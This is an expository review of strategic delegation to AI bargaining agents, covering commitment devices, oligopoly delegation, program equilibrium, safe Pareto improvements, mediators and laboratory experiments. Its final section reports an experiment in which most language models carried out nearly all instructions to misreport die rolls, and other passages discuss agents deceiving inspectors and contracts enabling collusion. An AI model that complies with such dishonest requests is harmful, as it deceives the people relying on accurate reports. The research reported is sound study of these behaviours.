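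Schelling describes the same problem among people who bargain by letter. An offer becomes final when its writer signs it, but by the time it arrives the other party may have signed an incompatible one. It helps to sign early. It also helps to be unreachable, since a commitment cannot deter someone who hasn't heard of it. Center on Long-Term Risk's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* treats these as choices for AI bargainers, who would decide which credible commitments to make (those that others believe will hold), when to make them, and what to learn about the other side's commitments first. A program could make itself unreachable simply by not reading any messages until its own offer is final.

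AI agents could make such contests more common. A person hiring a human negotiator has to choose from the people available, but Hadfield and Koh (2025) point out in *An Economy of AI Agents* that people can in principle choose an AI agent's preferences quite freely. They describe a game in which people first choose their agents' preferences and the agents then bargain. A principal often wants an agent that is less eager for a deal than they are. If both principals choose such agents, Hadfield and Koh warn, the result may be a race to the bottom that destroys surplus.

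### Two firms that choose quantities

In the 1980s, economists applied Schelling's idea to competing firms. John Vickers (1985) considered managers whose goals included output as well as profit. Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, considered managers paid on a mixture of profit and sales revenue. In their model, the owners of two firms first choose their managers' incentives. The managers then see each other's incentives and compete. The owners care only about profit, yet they almost never tell their managers to maximise it.

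A small example shows why. Two firms make the same product, in quantities *q₁* and *q₂*. The market price is *a* − *q₁* − *q₂*, each unit costs *c* to make, and *a* − *c* is 12. Firm 1 therefore earns

(12 − *q₁* − *q₂*) × *q₁*

For any given *q₂*, this multiplies two numbers that add up to 12 − *q₂*. Such a product is largest when the two numbers are equal, so firm 1's best output is

*q₁* = (12 − *q₂*) / 2

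The same rule holds for firm 2 with the labels swapped. Both rules are satisfied only when each firm makes 4 units. Each unit then sells for 4 more than it costs, and each firm earns 16. Under these rules, a firm cuts its output by half a unit for every extra unit it expects from its rival.

Now let the owner of firm 1 tell its agent to act as if each unit cost *d* less than it really does. The agent will make (12 + *d* − *q₂*) / 2 units. Firm 2 sees this and follows its old rule, and solving the two equations together gives

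*q₁* = 4 + 2*d*/3 and *q₂* = 4 − *d*/3

The real profit per unit is 12 minus total output, or 4 − *d*/3. Firm 1's real profit is therefore

(4 + 2*d*/3)(4 − *d*/3) = 16 + 4*d*/3 − 2*d*²/9

which is highest when *d* is 3. Firm 1 then makes 6 units and earns 18, while firm 2 makes 3 units and earns 9. Judged by itself, firm 1's agent is making a mistake, because the most profitable reply to 3 units is 4.5. The owner gains from the mistake because firm 2, expecting it, cuts its output from 4 to 3.

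In Fershtman and Judd's model, owners produce this effect through managers' pay. A manager paid only for revenue ignores costs, and one whose pay gives a weight of one quarter to revenue and three quarters to profit treats a unit cost of 12 as if it were 9. The owner of an AI agent could simply enter a false cost of 9.

If both owners do this, with *d₁* and *d₂* as the two false discounts, firm 1 makes 4 + (2*d₁* − *d₂*)/3 units and earns 4 − (*d₁* + *d₂*)/3 on each. Multiplying these and finding the highest point gives owner 1's best choice:

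*d₁* = 3 − *d₂*/4

When both owners follow this rule, each picks a discount of 2.4.

| | Outputs | Profits | Price above cost | Customers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Neither owner distorts** | 4 and 4 | 16 and 16 | 4 | 32 |
| **Only firm 1's owner does** | 6 and 3 | 18 and 9 | 3 | 40.5 |
| **Both owners do** | 4.8 and 4.8 | 11.52 and 11.52 | 2.4 | 46.08 |

The owners face a social dilemma. Both would earn more if neither distorted its agent's view of costs, but an owner who stopped alone would earn only 10.24. The distortion benefits customers. The difference between what they would have paid for the goods and what they do pay rises by 14.08, which is more than the 8.96 that the firms together lose, so total welfare rises. When two rigid agents fail to agree on the sale of a bicycle, no one gets a comparable benefit.

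Fershtman and Judd show that this effect fades as more firms enter the market, with the owners' best instructions approaching plain profit maximisation. The effect also depends on the rival's agent being able to respond. If firm 2 orders its agent to make exactly 4 units whatever happens, firm 1 gains nothing from an aggressive agent and does best by making 4 as well. Fershtman and Judd argue that owners facing uncertain demand or costs would not want to give such an order, because they hire managers to react to conditions that the owners cannot foresee. Adaptability is also a large part of the appeal of AI agents, and rivals can exploit it.

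### Firms that choose prices

The result reverses if the firms compete on price. Suppose they sell different brands, and each would sell 40 units if both sold at cost. For every dollar a firm adds to its price, it loses 3 sales, 2 of them to its rival. If each agent maximises its own firm's profit, each firm charges $10 above cost, sells 30 units and earns $300. If one firm raises its price by $3, the other's best reply is to raise its own by $1.

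An owner in this market wants a restrained agent, one known to act as if costs were higher than they are, because the rival will respond to a higher price by raising its own. When both owners do this, each firm charges $12 above cost, sells 28 units and earns $336. The owners are better off and their customers pay $2 more. If only one owner does it, that firm earns about $305 and its rival about $329, since the rival can raise its price and still undercut the first firm.

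Fershtman and Judd prove the general result for markets of this type, and *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives* (Sklivas, 1987) finds the same reversal. In both studies, markets move towards perfect competition when firms compete on quantity and towards collusion when they compete on price, even though the owners have made no agreement. Whether letting people program their agents' goals makes markets more or less competitive therefore depends on how firms compete, because each owner wants whatever distortion will make the other side react in a way that benefits the owner.

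### What the other side must see and believe

All of these examples assume that the other side knows the agent's instructions. Suppose firm 2 cannot see them but expects firm 1 to make 6 units, and so makes 3. The owner of firm 1 could then earn 20.25 instead of 18 by instructing the agent to make 4.5 units. Firm 2 can work this out, so it has no reason to expect 6. Neither firm could gain by changing its output alone only if each makes 4 units, which is what they would make without agents.

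Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, showed more generally that if outsiders cannot see the contracts, the Nash equilibria with agents have the same outcomes as those without agents. The result assumes that principal and agent have the same preferences over income and effort, and that everyone knows that some contract would solve the usual problems between them. Katz thought these conditions would typically fail. For example, a firm might pay its sales staff by revenue just to keep them working hard. Rivals who understood the reason could expect aggressive selling without reading a contract.

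Koçkesen and Ok (2002), in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*, found another way around the problem. In their example, one player can offer a responder either $1 or $5 out of $6, and both get nothing if the responder refuses. A responder who plays in person will accept $1, so the first player offers $1. But if the responder hires an agent who is paid only for refusing $1 or accepting $5, and the first player can read that contract, the first player will offer $5.

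Koçkesen and Ok argue that the offer should still be $5 if the first player sees the agent but not the contract. Hiring an agent costs money, and nobody would pay for one who accepts the same $1, so the agent must be one who rejects low offers. They prove that this is the only outcome if the first player's beliefs meet certain restrictions, only the responder can hire an agent, the cost is low enough and nobody can rewrite the contract later. The argument seems weaker for AI agents. People use them to save time, often at little cost, so the other side learns very little about an agent's instructions from seeing that there is one.

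Fershtman and Kalai (1997), in *Unobserved Delegation*, also describe cases in which unseen delegation benefits the principal. In their analysis, the benefit depends largely on whether the principal gives the agent incentives or direct orders, whether the parties meet repeatedly, and how likely the other side is to find out.

Visible instructions are still worth little if the principal can change them. When the buyer's agent stops at $45 and the seller's agent holds out for $50, the buyer can raise the limit and gain $20, or keep it and gain nothing. A seller who expects the buyer to raise it will hold out. Even the bet on the house can be undone. Schelling notes that the seller could offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer, and threaten otherwise to sell for $16,000, leaving the third party with nothing. The bet works only if the third party is hard to reach or has a reason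 never to make such deals.

Owners can change their managers' contracts without weakening them as commitments if they do so early enough. *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* assumes that owners rarely change these contracts, but *Observable and Renegotiable Contracts as Commitments to Cooperate* lets the owners of two firms renegotiate until the contracts become common knowledge, just before the managers compete. The contracts keep their strategic value and allow many more outcomes, including the one with the highest joint profit.

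### Delegation that supports cooperation

The two firms that choose quantities would earn the most together if each made 3 units, for a profit of 18 each. Agents that maximise profit cannot keep to this, because each would respond to the other's 3 units by making 4.5. But suppose each owner gives its agent a fixed bonus for reaching a profit of 18, and nothing extra for exceeding it. If both agents make 3 units, both get the bonus and neither has a reason to make more.

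The bonus also gives owners a reason not to cheat. If owner 1 goes back to plain profit maximisation, firm 1's agent will produce half of 12 − *q₂*, and the other agent can secure its bonus in equilibrium only by producing 6 units. Firm 1 would then produce 3 units and earn 9 instead of 18. The scheme also allows other equilibria. For example, if both agents produce 6 units, neither can reach the target by changing its own output.

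*Observable Contracts* (Fershtman, Judd and Kalai, 1991) proves the stronger result that, if everyone knows the contracts, any outcome that is Pareto-optimal for the principals can become the only equilibrium that doesn't rest on empty threats. Such contracts could preserve the fish in the earlier lake example, where two boat owners are tempted to take too much. Between the two firms, they would amount to collusion, and customers would pay 2 more per unit than if the firms' owners had never used agents.

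An agent that could not overfish would not save the lake, because the other owner would still earn 4 by overfishing and only 3 by holding back. The agent's own owner would earn 1. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) makes the general point that in prisoner's dilemmas, no one-sided, unconditional commitment leads both players to cooperate. If the agent instead limits its catch only when the other agent has the same rule, the other owner earns 3 by adopting the rule and 2 by overfishing. For this to work, each side has to learn the other's rule, for example by using programs that read each other.

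### Can AI agents commit?

Software has some advantages over a human delegate. A company can publish a program, let others test a copy, and fix the version in advance, whereas nobody can copy a human negotiator or check what the boss said in private. Hammond and colleagues suggest that AI agents could serve as commitment devices that act on complicated conditions, including some that no ordinary contract would cover. An AI system could also promise to erase a trade secret after using it, while people cannot forget at will. Hammond and colleagues call the ability to commit "dual-use" because it can bring new risks as well as new agreements.

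Other parties may not need to read an agent's instructions if they can watch it work. Fershtman and Judd defend their assumption that managers know each other's incentives by saying that managers would learn them through repeated dealings. An agent that negotiates thousands of times a month could give its opponents far more to learn from than any human manager does, as long as the opponents share what they see and the agent's owner doesn't change it.

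Today's agents fit the theory poorly in other respects. Many language-model agents follow a prompt, which the other side normally cannot see and the principal can rewrite in seconds. A buyer could show the seller a prompt with a limit of $45 and then run a different one. *Conditional Recall* (2025) describes this as a general problem for commitments based on source code, which may be impossible to inspect fully and may change after the inspection. Full disclosure can also hurt the buyer. The buyer wants to prove that the agent will stop at $45, but its full instructions might reveal that the bicycle is worth $70 to the buyer.

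Even an honest, unchangeable prompt would not determine what the agent does, and an instruction to be stubborn is worthless as a commitment if the agent gives in anyway. Hadfield and Koh stress that developers cannot be sure what goals their systems are pursuing, and they cite research that casts doubt on whether language models have stable preferences that people can steer. In Project Deal, a trial in which AI agents traded real goods for people, instructions to bargain aggressively had only a weak effect.

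*Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, a forum post about much more advanced systems, questions an assumption common in early writing on AI safety, that such systems could verify each other's commitments by examining one another directly. Systems built like today's neural networks may be as opaque to each other as human brains are. They might even be worse than people at judging each other's honesty, since people share an evolutionary history and two separately trained systems may have little in common. More capable systems might eventually redesign themselves to be easier to read, but a system could still deceive an inspector by arranging something in its surroundings before the inspection.

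The post argues that mechanisms are more promising when they are simple enough for outsiders to understand and separate from the complicated system that uses them. A spending limit enforced by a payment company is a modest example. The seller would not have to understand the buyer's agent, only trust the payment company's word that no payment above $45 will go through today. The company would have to refuse if the buyer asked for a higher limit an hour later. Schelling imagined institutions of this kind, whose business would depend on a reputation for never renegotiating. It is less clear who would want to run one for shoppers, since a payment company that earns fees on completed sales loses money whenever a rigid limit prevents a sale.

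Large companies can also commit by staking their own reputation. Schelling observed that a party with many other negotiations under way can credibly refuse a concession because everyone else would demand it too. A retailer whose software bargains with thousands of suppliers can do this, but a small supplier with one big customer can't. It works only if the other suppliers would find out about the concession, so a supplier who knows that the retailer keeps its contracts secret has less reason to believe that the software's offer is final.

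## Theory: what to tell an agent when others can adapt to it

In the theory of strategic delegation, a false instruction usually helps a principal only if the other side knows about it. When agents learn from experience, even a secret false instruction can help, because the other agent adapts to the behavior it produces. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, study users whose agents repeatedly play the same game against each other. Each user gives their agent private information, such as what an item is worth to them or what their goods cost to make. The agents learn to keep their regret low, where regret is the gap between what an agent earned and what it would have earned by playing the best single action in every round. Advertisers already use software of this general type when they enter a few figures on a website and let its agent bid for advertising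 space.

A user can gain by lying to their own agent, even one that is trying to help, because a false report changes how the agent plays and so changes what the opponent's agent learns to do. The users are therefore playing a "meta-game" in which each chooses what to report. In one of Kolumbus and Nisan's examples, a firm gains by lying alone, but both firms lose if both lie. The earlier case of two owners who gave their agents false costs had the same result, but here neither agent needs to see the other's instructions.

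Lying on both sides does not always hurt. In another of their games, one user has an action that is better whatever the other side does, and earns 2 if the agent knows this. The opponent's agent learns to expect that action and picks the reply that suits its own user. If the first user exaggerates the value of the alternative, the first user's agent will sometimes choose it, the opponent's agent will change its reply, and the first user can earn up to 3.5. When both users report whatever serves them best, they earn almost 3 and 4, which is more than either earns when both are honest. In simple games where the two sides want opposite things, such as matching pennies, a user can usually gain by being the only one to lie, but if both users report whatever serves them best, they earn the same as if both had been honest.

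### Honest reports in two kinds of auction

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. A person bidding for themselves has no reason to misstate an item's value, because their bid decides whether they win but not what they pay. *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (2021), a companion paper by Kolumbus and Nisan, shows that people can have a reason to misstate the value when learning agents bid for them.

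Suppose an advertising slot is worth $1 to one advertiser and 50 cents to another, and both tell their agents the true value. Each agent gives every possible bid a weight, raises the weights of bids that would have earned more, and bids in proportion to the weights. The first agent soon learns to bid above 50 cents, since such bids always win. From then on the second agent loses no matter what it bids, so it has no reason to prefer a bid of 50 cents to one of 10. Its bids stay scattered between zero and 50 cents, and the first advertiser pays about 27 cents on average instead of 50.

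Now suppose the slot is worth only 40 cents to the first advertiser. If the advertiser reports this honestly, its agent will lose to the agent whose user values the slot at 50 cents. If the advertiser claims the slot is worth $1, its agent will bid as before, win, and pay about 27 cents, a gain of 13 cents each time. The lie also gives the slot to the advertiser who values it less, which wastes 10 cents of value in every auction.

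In a first-price auction, the winner pays their own bid. The first agent now learns to bid as little as it can while still winning. Whenever its bid drops below 50 cents, the second agent can win at a profit and learns to do so. The second agent ends up bidding about 50 cents and the first just above that. An advertiser who values the slot at 40 cents but claims $1 would win and pay about 50 cents, losing 10 cents each time, so it does best to tell its agent the true value. People bidding for themselves in such an auction have a reason to bid less than the item is worth to them, but here the agent works out how much less.

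The proofs cover two bidders whose values stay fixed over a very long series of auctions, and the first-price result also assumes that the pattern of bids settles down. Earlier research found that second-price auctions do work as intended if the agents first spend a long period bidding at random. Kolumbus and Nisan also expect auctioneers to lose less when there are many advertisers. First-price auctions don't always solve the problem. When Kolumbus and Nisan simulated a first-price sale of two slots, the auctioneer received 11% of the value under the users' best reports, compared with 31% under honest reports. *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (2024) finds that second-price auctions are also not stable if users can have their agents pay one another. All these results fit automated bidding far better than an assistant that buys one television a year, because the assistant has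 no series of rounds to learn from.

### Programs that read each other

When agents' instructions are open to inspection, a principal can make its own agent's instructions depend on the other side's. *Program equilibrium* (van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, 2011) traces this idea to a 1988 paper by Howard. Tennenholtz (2004) formalized it in *Program Equilibrium*, where principals submit programs to a shared computer and each program can read the others before choosing an action.

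The two boat owners on the lake could use such programs to enforce the matching rule described earlier. Each would submit a program that limits the catch if the other owner's program is identical, and overfishes otherwise.

The two texts match, so both boats limit their catch and each owner earns 3. If the first owner submits any other program, the texts will differ and the second owner's program will overfish. The first owner can then earn only 2 by overfishing as well, or 1 by holding back, so they do better to keep the original program. The second owner has the same reason to keep theirs. The pair is a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs, which Tennenholtz calls a program equilibrium. Neither owner can get the 4 that comes from overfishing while the other holds back, because changing one program makes the other overfish.

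This equilibrium breaks easily. As *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out, adding a comment to one program makes the texts differ, even though the comment doesn't change what the program does. Two owners who wrote the same rule independently would almost certainly word it differently, and both boats would overfish.

One solution is to compare what the programs do instead of how they are written. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) describes a program that searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will limit its catch. It limits its own catch if it finds one and overfishes if it doesn't. No other program can exploit it, as long as its proof system proves only true statements.

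It is less obvious what happens when two such programs meet, since each seems to be waiting for the other. Both will limit their catch if they search through long enough proofs. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. If there is a proof that both programs limit their catch, both will find it and do so, which makes the statement true. The proof system can establish this link from "provable" to "true" by reading the two programs. Löb's theorem says that whenever a system can establish that link for a statement, it can also prove the statement itself, so the proof the programs need exists. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) puts this reasoning into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

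*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a simpler program that simulates its opponent. With a small probability, say 5%, it limits its catch without running the simulation. Otherwise it simulates how the other program would act against it and does the same. When two such programs meet, each simulation can start another, but every level has a 5% chance of stopping, so the chain has about 20 levels on average. It always ends in a decision to limit the catch, which every level above copies. An owner whose program overfishes regardless would earn 4 one time in 20 and 2 otherwise, an average of 2.1 instead of 3. Three boats are harder to handle because each simulation has to simulate two other programs. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) notes that each simulation then starts nearly two more on average, so the number keeps growing.

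Robust programs don't determine which agreement the owners will reach. Tennenholtz proves that programs can support any outcome the players' strategies can produce, as long as each player gets at least what they could secure if the others tried to hold them down. On the lake, that minimum is 2. Mutual overfishing is therefore still an equilibrium, and so is an arrangement in which the first owner overfishes two years in five while the second never does. The first owner then averages 3.4 and the second 2.2, and the second can only accept this or break the arrangement and get 2. The owners still have to bargain over which binding deal to make, and if their programs require different deals, both may overfish.

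The theory also assumes that each side reads the program that will actually run. Tennenholtz's shared computer ensures this, and a trading platform that hosted both agents might do the same. For cases without such a host, Duclaux and colleagues study partial transparency, in which a program has only a belief about its opponent, perhaps from asking it test questions or knowing which family of models it belongs to. In their experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, more transparency made more cooperation possible in equilibrium and led to more cooperation in simulations where successful programs spread. But Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* warns that transparency could also make aggressive commitments more credible and so more attractive. Researchers have since tested matching rules with language models.

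### Improving the outcome without predicting it

When two sides cannot agree on a deal, they could toss a coin, as the two cars on the autobahn did. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, explain why this may fail in the game of Chicken, where two drivers race towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. If each driver expects the other to swerve, each thinks a coin toss would leave them worse off. A driver who expects to swerve also has a reason to hide it, to get better terms.

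Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, look for agreements that principals can accept whatever they expect to happen. A safe Pareto improvement is a joint change to the agents' instructions that leaves no principal worse off, no matter how the agents would have played without it.

In the main example, two countries want the same oil-rich desert. Each has appointed a commission to decide whether to raise an army and whether to demand the desert or yield it. The first country's payoff comes first in each cell.

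| | Army, demand | Army, yield | No army, demand | No army, yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Army, demand** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Army, yield** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **No army, demand** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **No army, yield** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Having an army is better whatever the other side does, so both commissions will raise one. That leaves the four cells at the top left. If both demand the desert, there is a war and each country gets −3. In one equilibrium the first country demands and the second yields, and in another they swap roles. The payoffs give no reason to expect one equilibrium over the other, so two excellent strategists could still end up at war.

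The countries can prevent this by changing both commissions' instructions. Neither commission may raise an army. If both demand the desert anyway, the result is worth 1 to each country, but the commissions must treat it as worth −3.

The commissions now face the same payoffs as in the top left of the table, so they should make the same choices as before. If one would have demanded the desert and the other yielded, they still do, and the countries still get 2 and 0. If there would have been a war, both now demand the desert without an army, and each country gets 1 instead of −3. Nobody has to know how likely war was. For example, if each commission would have demanded the desert a quarter of the time, war would have broken out one time in 16, and each country's average payoff rises from 0.75 to 1.

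The false figure of −3 is essential. A commission that knew a clash was harmless would always demand the desert, since demanding it brings 1 instead of 0 if the other side also demands it, and 2 instead of 1 if the other side yields. Both countries would then get 1, so a country whose rival would otherwise have backed down would get 1 instead of 2.

Each country must also make its instructions depend on the other's, because a country that disarmed alone would get −5. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that program equilibrium can achieve this. Each country's program plays the new game if the other's program is analogous, and otherwise raises an army and demands the desert. The countries could also sign a contract that takes effect only when both have signed.

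The argument assumes that the agents ignore any action that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in their labels. Oesterheld and Conitzer also assume that the agents have no aims of their own and cannot make further commitments once they have their instructions. The assumption about labels is reasonable for an agent that looks only at payoffs, but a language model may also respond to the wording. If it made bolder demands when no armies were involved, a country could get 1 where its rival would otherwise have yielded and left it with 2, so the improvement would no longer be safe.

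It is also hard to check whether an agent really treats a harmless clash as a disaster. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) therefore avoids false payoffs and looks for improvements that rely only on commitments the parties can verify afterwards. In its version of Chicken, each driver loses 9 in a crash. If one dares and the other swerves, the one who dares gets 5 and the one who swerves gets 1. If both swerve, each gets 3. The second driver can also concede outright, which gives the first driver 8 and the second nothing. Without an agreement, the second driver would never concede, because swerving is better.

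Under the agreement, each driver writes "dare" or "swerve" on paper, and what they write determines what they do. If the first driver writes "dare" and the second "swerve", the second concedes and the first pays the second 3, leaving them with 5 and 3 instead of 5 and 1. If both write "dare", a lottery makes them crash five times out of 12 and swerve otherwise, so each loses 2 on average instead of 9. Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the drivers have the same reasons to write each word as they had to take the matching action, and no outcome is worse for either. In randomly generated games, allowing such payments made safe improvements considerably more common and larger than under earlier methods.

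Principals may still refuse to take part. A research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk notes that if conflict becomes less damaging, a party may demand more than it otherwise would. Others who foresee this may stay out. The parties may also insist on different improvements, which brings back the bargaining problem. And it may be too late for any agreement if both have already committed to incompatible demands.

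*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) offers a partial answer, using programs that replace the original outcome only if it would have been wasteful. It gives conditions under which each party would choose to take part. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, one condition is being able to verify how the other side's program would have acted in different circumstances, which would be hard for today's agents.

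### Third parties that set the rules

A platform or regulator may be able to change the game when the principals cannot. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) extends the idea of safe improvements to this case. It shows that an outsider can sometimes tell which of two games will turn out better without predicting how people will play either one. More often, the outsider has to make that prediction.

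The position paper *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare* (Madmon and Tennenholtz) argues that mediators should influence which agents people deploy as well as how those agents interact. In its example, two companies negotiating a contract each choose between a cheap model and a better, more expensive one, and the second company can also add a tool that looks up market prices. The tool makes the deal slightly more valuable but mainly strengthens the second company's bargaining position. Whatever the other company chooses, each is best off using the cheap model, and the second is best off adding the tool.

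| | First company | Second company | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No intervention: cheap models and the tool** | 3.90 | 3.90 | 7.80 |
| **Better models, no tool** | 3.91 | 4.23 | 8.14 |
| **Tool banned: cheap models** | 4.62 | 3.85 | 8.47 |

Both companies would prefer better models and no tool to what they get without intervention, but neither would stick to that choice. If the platform bans the tool, both still choose the cheap model. The ban raises the total by 0.67, but the second company loses 0.05, so the ban is not a Pareto improvement and the second company has a reason to oppose it.

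A mediator can also use payments. Suppose two companies' agents can communicate in free text or in a structured format. If both use free text, the companies get 5 and 3; if both use the structured format, they get 3 and 5; and if the formats differ, each loses 2. The mediator promises 8 to any company that chooses free text while the other doesn't. Free text is now better for each company whatever the other does, so both choose it and the mediator never has to pay. However, the companies must believe the promise, and the mediator has decided which of them gets the 5. The mediator could instead toss a coin to pick a format and recommend it to both. Neither company would gain by ignoring the recommendation if it expected the other to follow it, and each would get 4 on average. In other cases, a platform could influence the companies' choices by deciding how much to tell them about its users'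 preferences.

Madmon and Tennenholtz also tried mediation on results from GLEE, a large set of simulated dealings between 13 language models. They modeled two people each choosing a model to bargain for them, with payoffs set to that pair of models' average bargaining results. Allowing only Google's Gemini models, except one older one, raised the total payoff by about 11%. When the older model was allowed too, there was a second equilibrium with a lower total than under no restriction. Recommending particular pairs of models and rewarding users who followed the advice raised the total by about 30%, or about 20% after subtracting the rewards.

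These gains assume that the mediator knows the payoffs and that users respond to them perfectly. The models are also old, and a better list would have to be chosen again for new ones. Madmon and Tennenholtz accept that intervention can stifle innovation or harm outsiders, such as the makers of a banned tool, and they call for ways to tell when it is worthwhile. A mediator may also have its own interests. For example, a platform that sells its own models would have a financial incentive to conclude that everyone is better off using them.

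Even a well-meaning rule-setter can be manipulated. *The Poisoned Apple Effect* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) considers a regulator who chooses among eight sets of rules for a market to make its outcomes as fair as possible. The sets differ in what the agents know about each other, whether they may exchange messages and whether there is a deadline. Two people, Alice and Bob, then choose which AI models will bargain for them. The fairness score is 1 for an equal split and falls as the split becomes less equal.

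In the main example, Alice and Bob can choose from four models. The fairest rules, which allow messages and keep some information private, give Alice 0.49 and Bob 0.50, with a fairness score of 1.000. Alice then releases a fifth model, which Bob may use too. If the rules stayed the same, Alice would switch to the new model and get 0.51, Bob would get 0.40, and fairness would fall to 0.976. The regulator therefore switches to rules that ban messages and reveal the private information, with a fairness score of 0.990. Neither person uses the new model under these rules, but its release still raises Alice's result by 0.03 to 0.52 and lowers Bob's by 0.04 to 0.46. Bob would have lost 0.10 if the regulator had kept the old rules.

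Shapira and colleagues repeated the exercise in more than 50,000 simulated cases. Sometimes adding a model helped one person and hurt the other, and in about a third of those cases neither person used the new model. When the regulator left the rules unchanged, its score fell in roughly 40% of cases. New models often improved the outcome when the regulator aimed for the highest total payoff, but often made it worse when the regulator aimed for fairness.

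The simulations show that the effect is possible, but they are weak evidence of how often it would occur in practice. Their payoffs are statistical estimates from games between 13 older models. The formula printed in the appendix adds the effect of the rules to the effect of the pair of models. If the simulations used that formula, the same models would be the best choices under every set of rules and a new model could never change which rules are fairest, so the reported results must come from a different calculation. The fairness score also counts a failure to agree as perfectly fair, which makes it an odd target, since a real regulator would probably care about failed deals. A regulator would also be unlikely to rewrite a market's rules over a difference between 0.976 and 0.990, which for a single deal is roughly the difference between a 58–42 split and a 55–45 one.

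## Laboratory experiments with people who delegate

The theory of delegation assumes that principals give their agents the instructions with the highest payoff. Laboratory experiments show what instructions people give when real money depends on them, and how people treat an agent that works for someone else. The results seem to conflict. In some experiments people became more cooperative when a machine acted for them, and in others they became less honest.

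### Deciding in advance

In 2019 Celso de Melo, Stacy Marsella and Jonathan Gratch published five experiments, with a total of 1,225 volunteers, on a social dilemma involving self-driving cars. Some participants made each choice as it came up, and others programmed their car beforehand. Pacific Standard's *Will Autonomous Vehicles Make Us Better People?* illustrates the difference with air conditioning. A person at a red light tends to switch it on without thinking, while a person planning ahead is more likely to consider how that affects everyone else.

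The participants who programmed their cars cooperated more, which surprised the researchers. In USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making* (2019), Gratch explains that earlier work on human go-betweens had led the team to expect more selfishness. The researchers think people who plan ahead feel less drawn to an immediate reward. According to Cosmos' *User-programmed autonomous vehicles favour cooperation over competition*, the second experiment supported this explanation, and the fifth found the same effect in an abstract game without cars.

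Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2022), in *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, studied larger groups of six players. Each player starts with 40 units of money and pays 0, 2 or 4 units into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reaches 120, everyone keeps what they have left. If it doesn't, there is a 90% chance that everyone loses the rest of their money. The game is a simple model of problems such as climate change, where a group must pay now to avoid a likely disaster later.

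Cooperation is easier here than on the lake, where each boat owner earned more by overfishing whatever the other did. If five players give 2 in every round, the sixth keeps 20 by doing the same. By giving less, the sixth would leave the group's fund short and could expect to keep at most 4. But if nobody else gives anything, giving is pointless, because one player's 40 units cannot fill the fund. Cooperation therefore depends largely on whether the players trust one another to give.

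In 12 groups, people played the game themselves. In 15 groups, each person picked one of five ready-made agents, such as one that always gave 2 or one that gave only when the others had given little. In eight groups, people set the rules of their own agent. They could not change anything once the game began.

Eight of the 12 groups without agents reached the target, compared with 13 of the 15 that used ready-made agents and 7 of the 8 that used customised ones. With so few groups, even if delegation had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in five (comparing 8 of 12 with the combined 20 of 23 for agents). Payoffs also varied more among people who used agents, so members of a group that reached the target could still earn unequal amounts.

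Fernández Domingos and colleagues think that the agents worked as commitment devices. A person who sees others giving nothing may stop paying out of anger or fear of being exploited, but an agent keeps to the plan. The experiments with cars suggest that the commitment doesn't have to be binding, since people who programmed their cars still cooperated more even when they could reprogram them along the way. In a related study by de Melo, which Fernández Domingos and colleagues describe, people acted more fairly through a machine than in person. They were just as fair without a machine when they had to state in advance what they would do in every possible situation. Most of the effect may therefore come from planning ahead, whether or not a machine carries out the plan.

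The benefit did not carry over to mixed groups. When three people played alongside three agents taken from successful customised groups, 11 of 16 groups reached the target, about the same share as without agents. In the groups that failed, 80% of the people believed the humans had contributed more, although the agents had contributed very slightly more.

### Asking a machine to cheat

In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) used a task with no other players. Each participant saw ten die rolls, reported each one, and earned one cent per point reported. The rolls totalled 35, so a person who reported ten sixes would earn 60 cents instead of 35.

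The researchers randomly assigned 597 people either to report the rolls themselves or to hand the job to a simple program in one of three ways. Some wrote a rule for what to report after each possible roll. Some chose one of three sets of examples for the program to learn from. Others set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". In a second experiment with 801 people, those offered a program could choose whether to use it, and about half did.

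| | People who were honest or asked for honesty |
|---|---|
| **Reported the rolls themselves** | about 95% |
| **Wrote rules for a program** | about 75% |
| **Chose examples for a program** | about 50% |
| **Set a goal on a dial** | about 15% |

The results were similar whether people had to delegate or chose to. Köbis and colleagues attribute the results to the moral discomfort of cheating openly. Someone who writes "if the roll is 1, report 6" has to know that this is a lie, while someone who turns a dial towards profit never has to spell it out. The dial makes people look somewhat less honest than the other methods do, because only one of its seven positions counts as honest. But the researchers found the same pattern when they compared the average rolls that people and programs reported.

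In a later experiment, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, once for a human agent and once for a machine. People asked for some cheating in about a quarter of the instructions, roughly the same share as with written rules, and they did not ask machines to cheat more than they asked humans to. Most human agents refused to cheat as fully as they were told to, though refusing cost them money, but three of the four language models complied with 98% of such requests, and Meta's Llama 3.3 complied with 79%.

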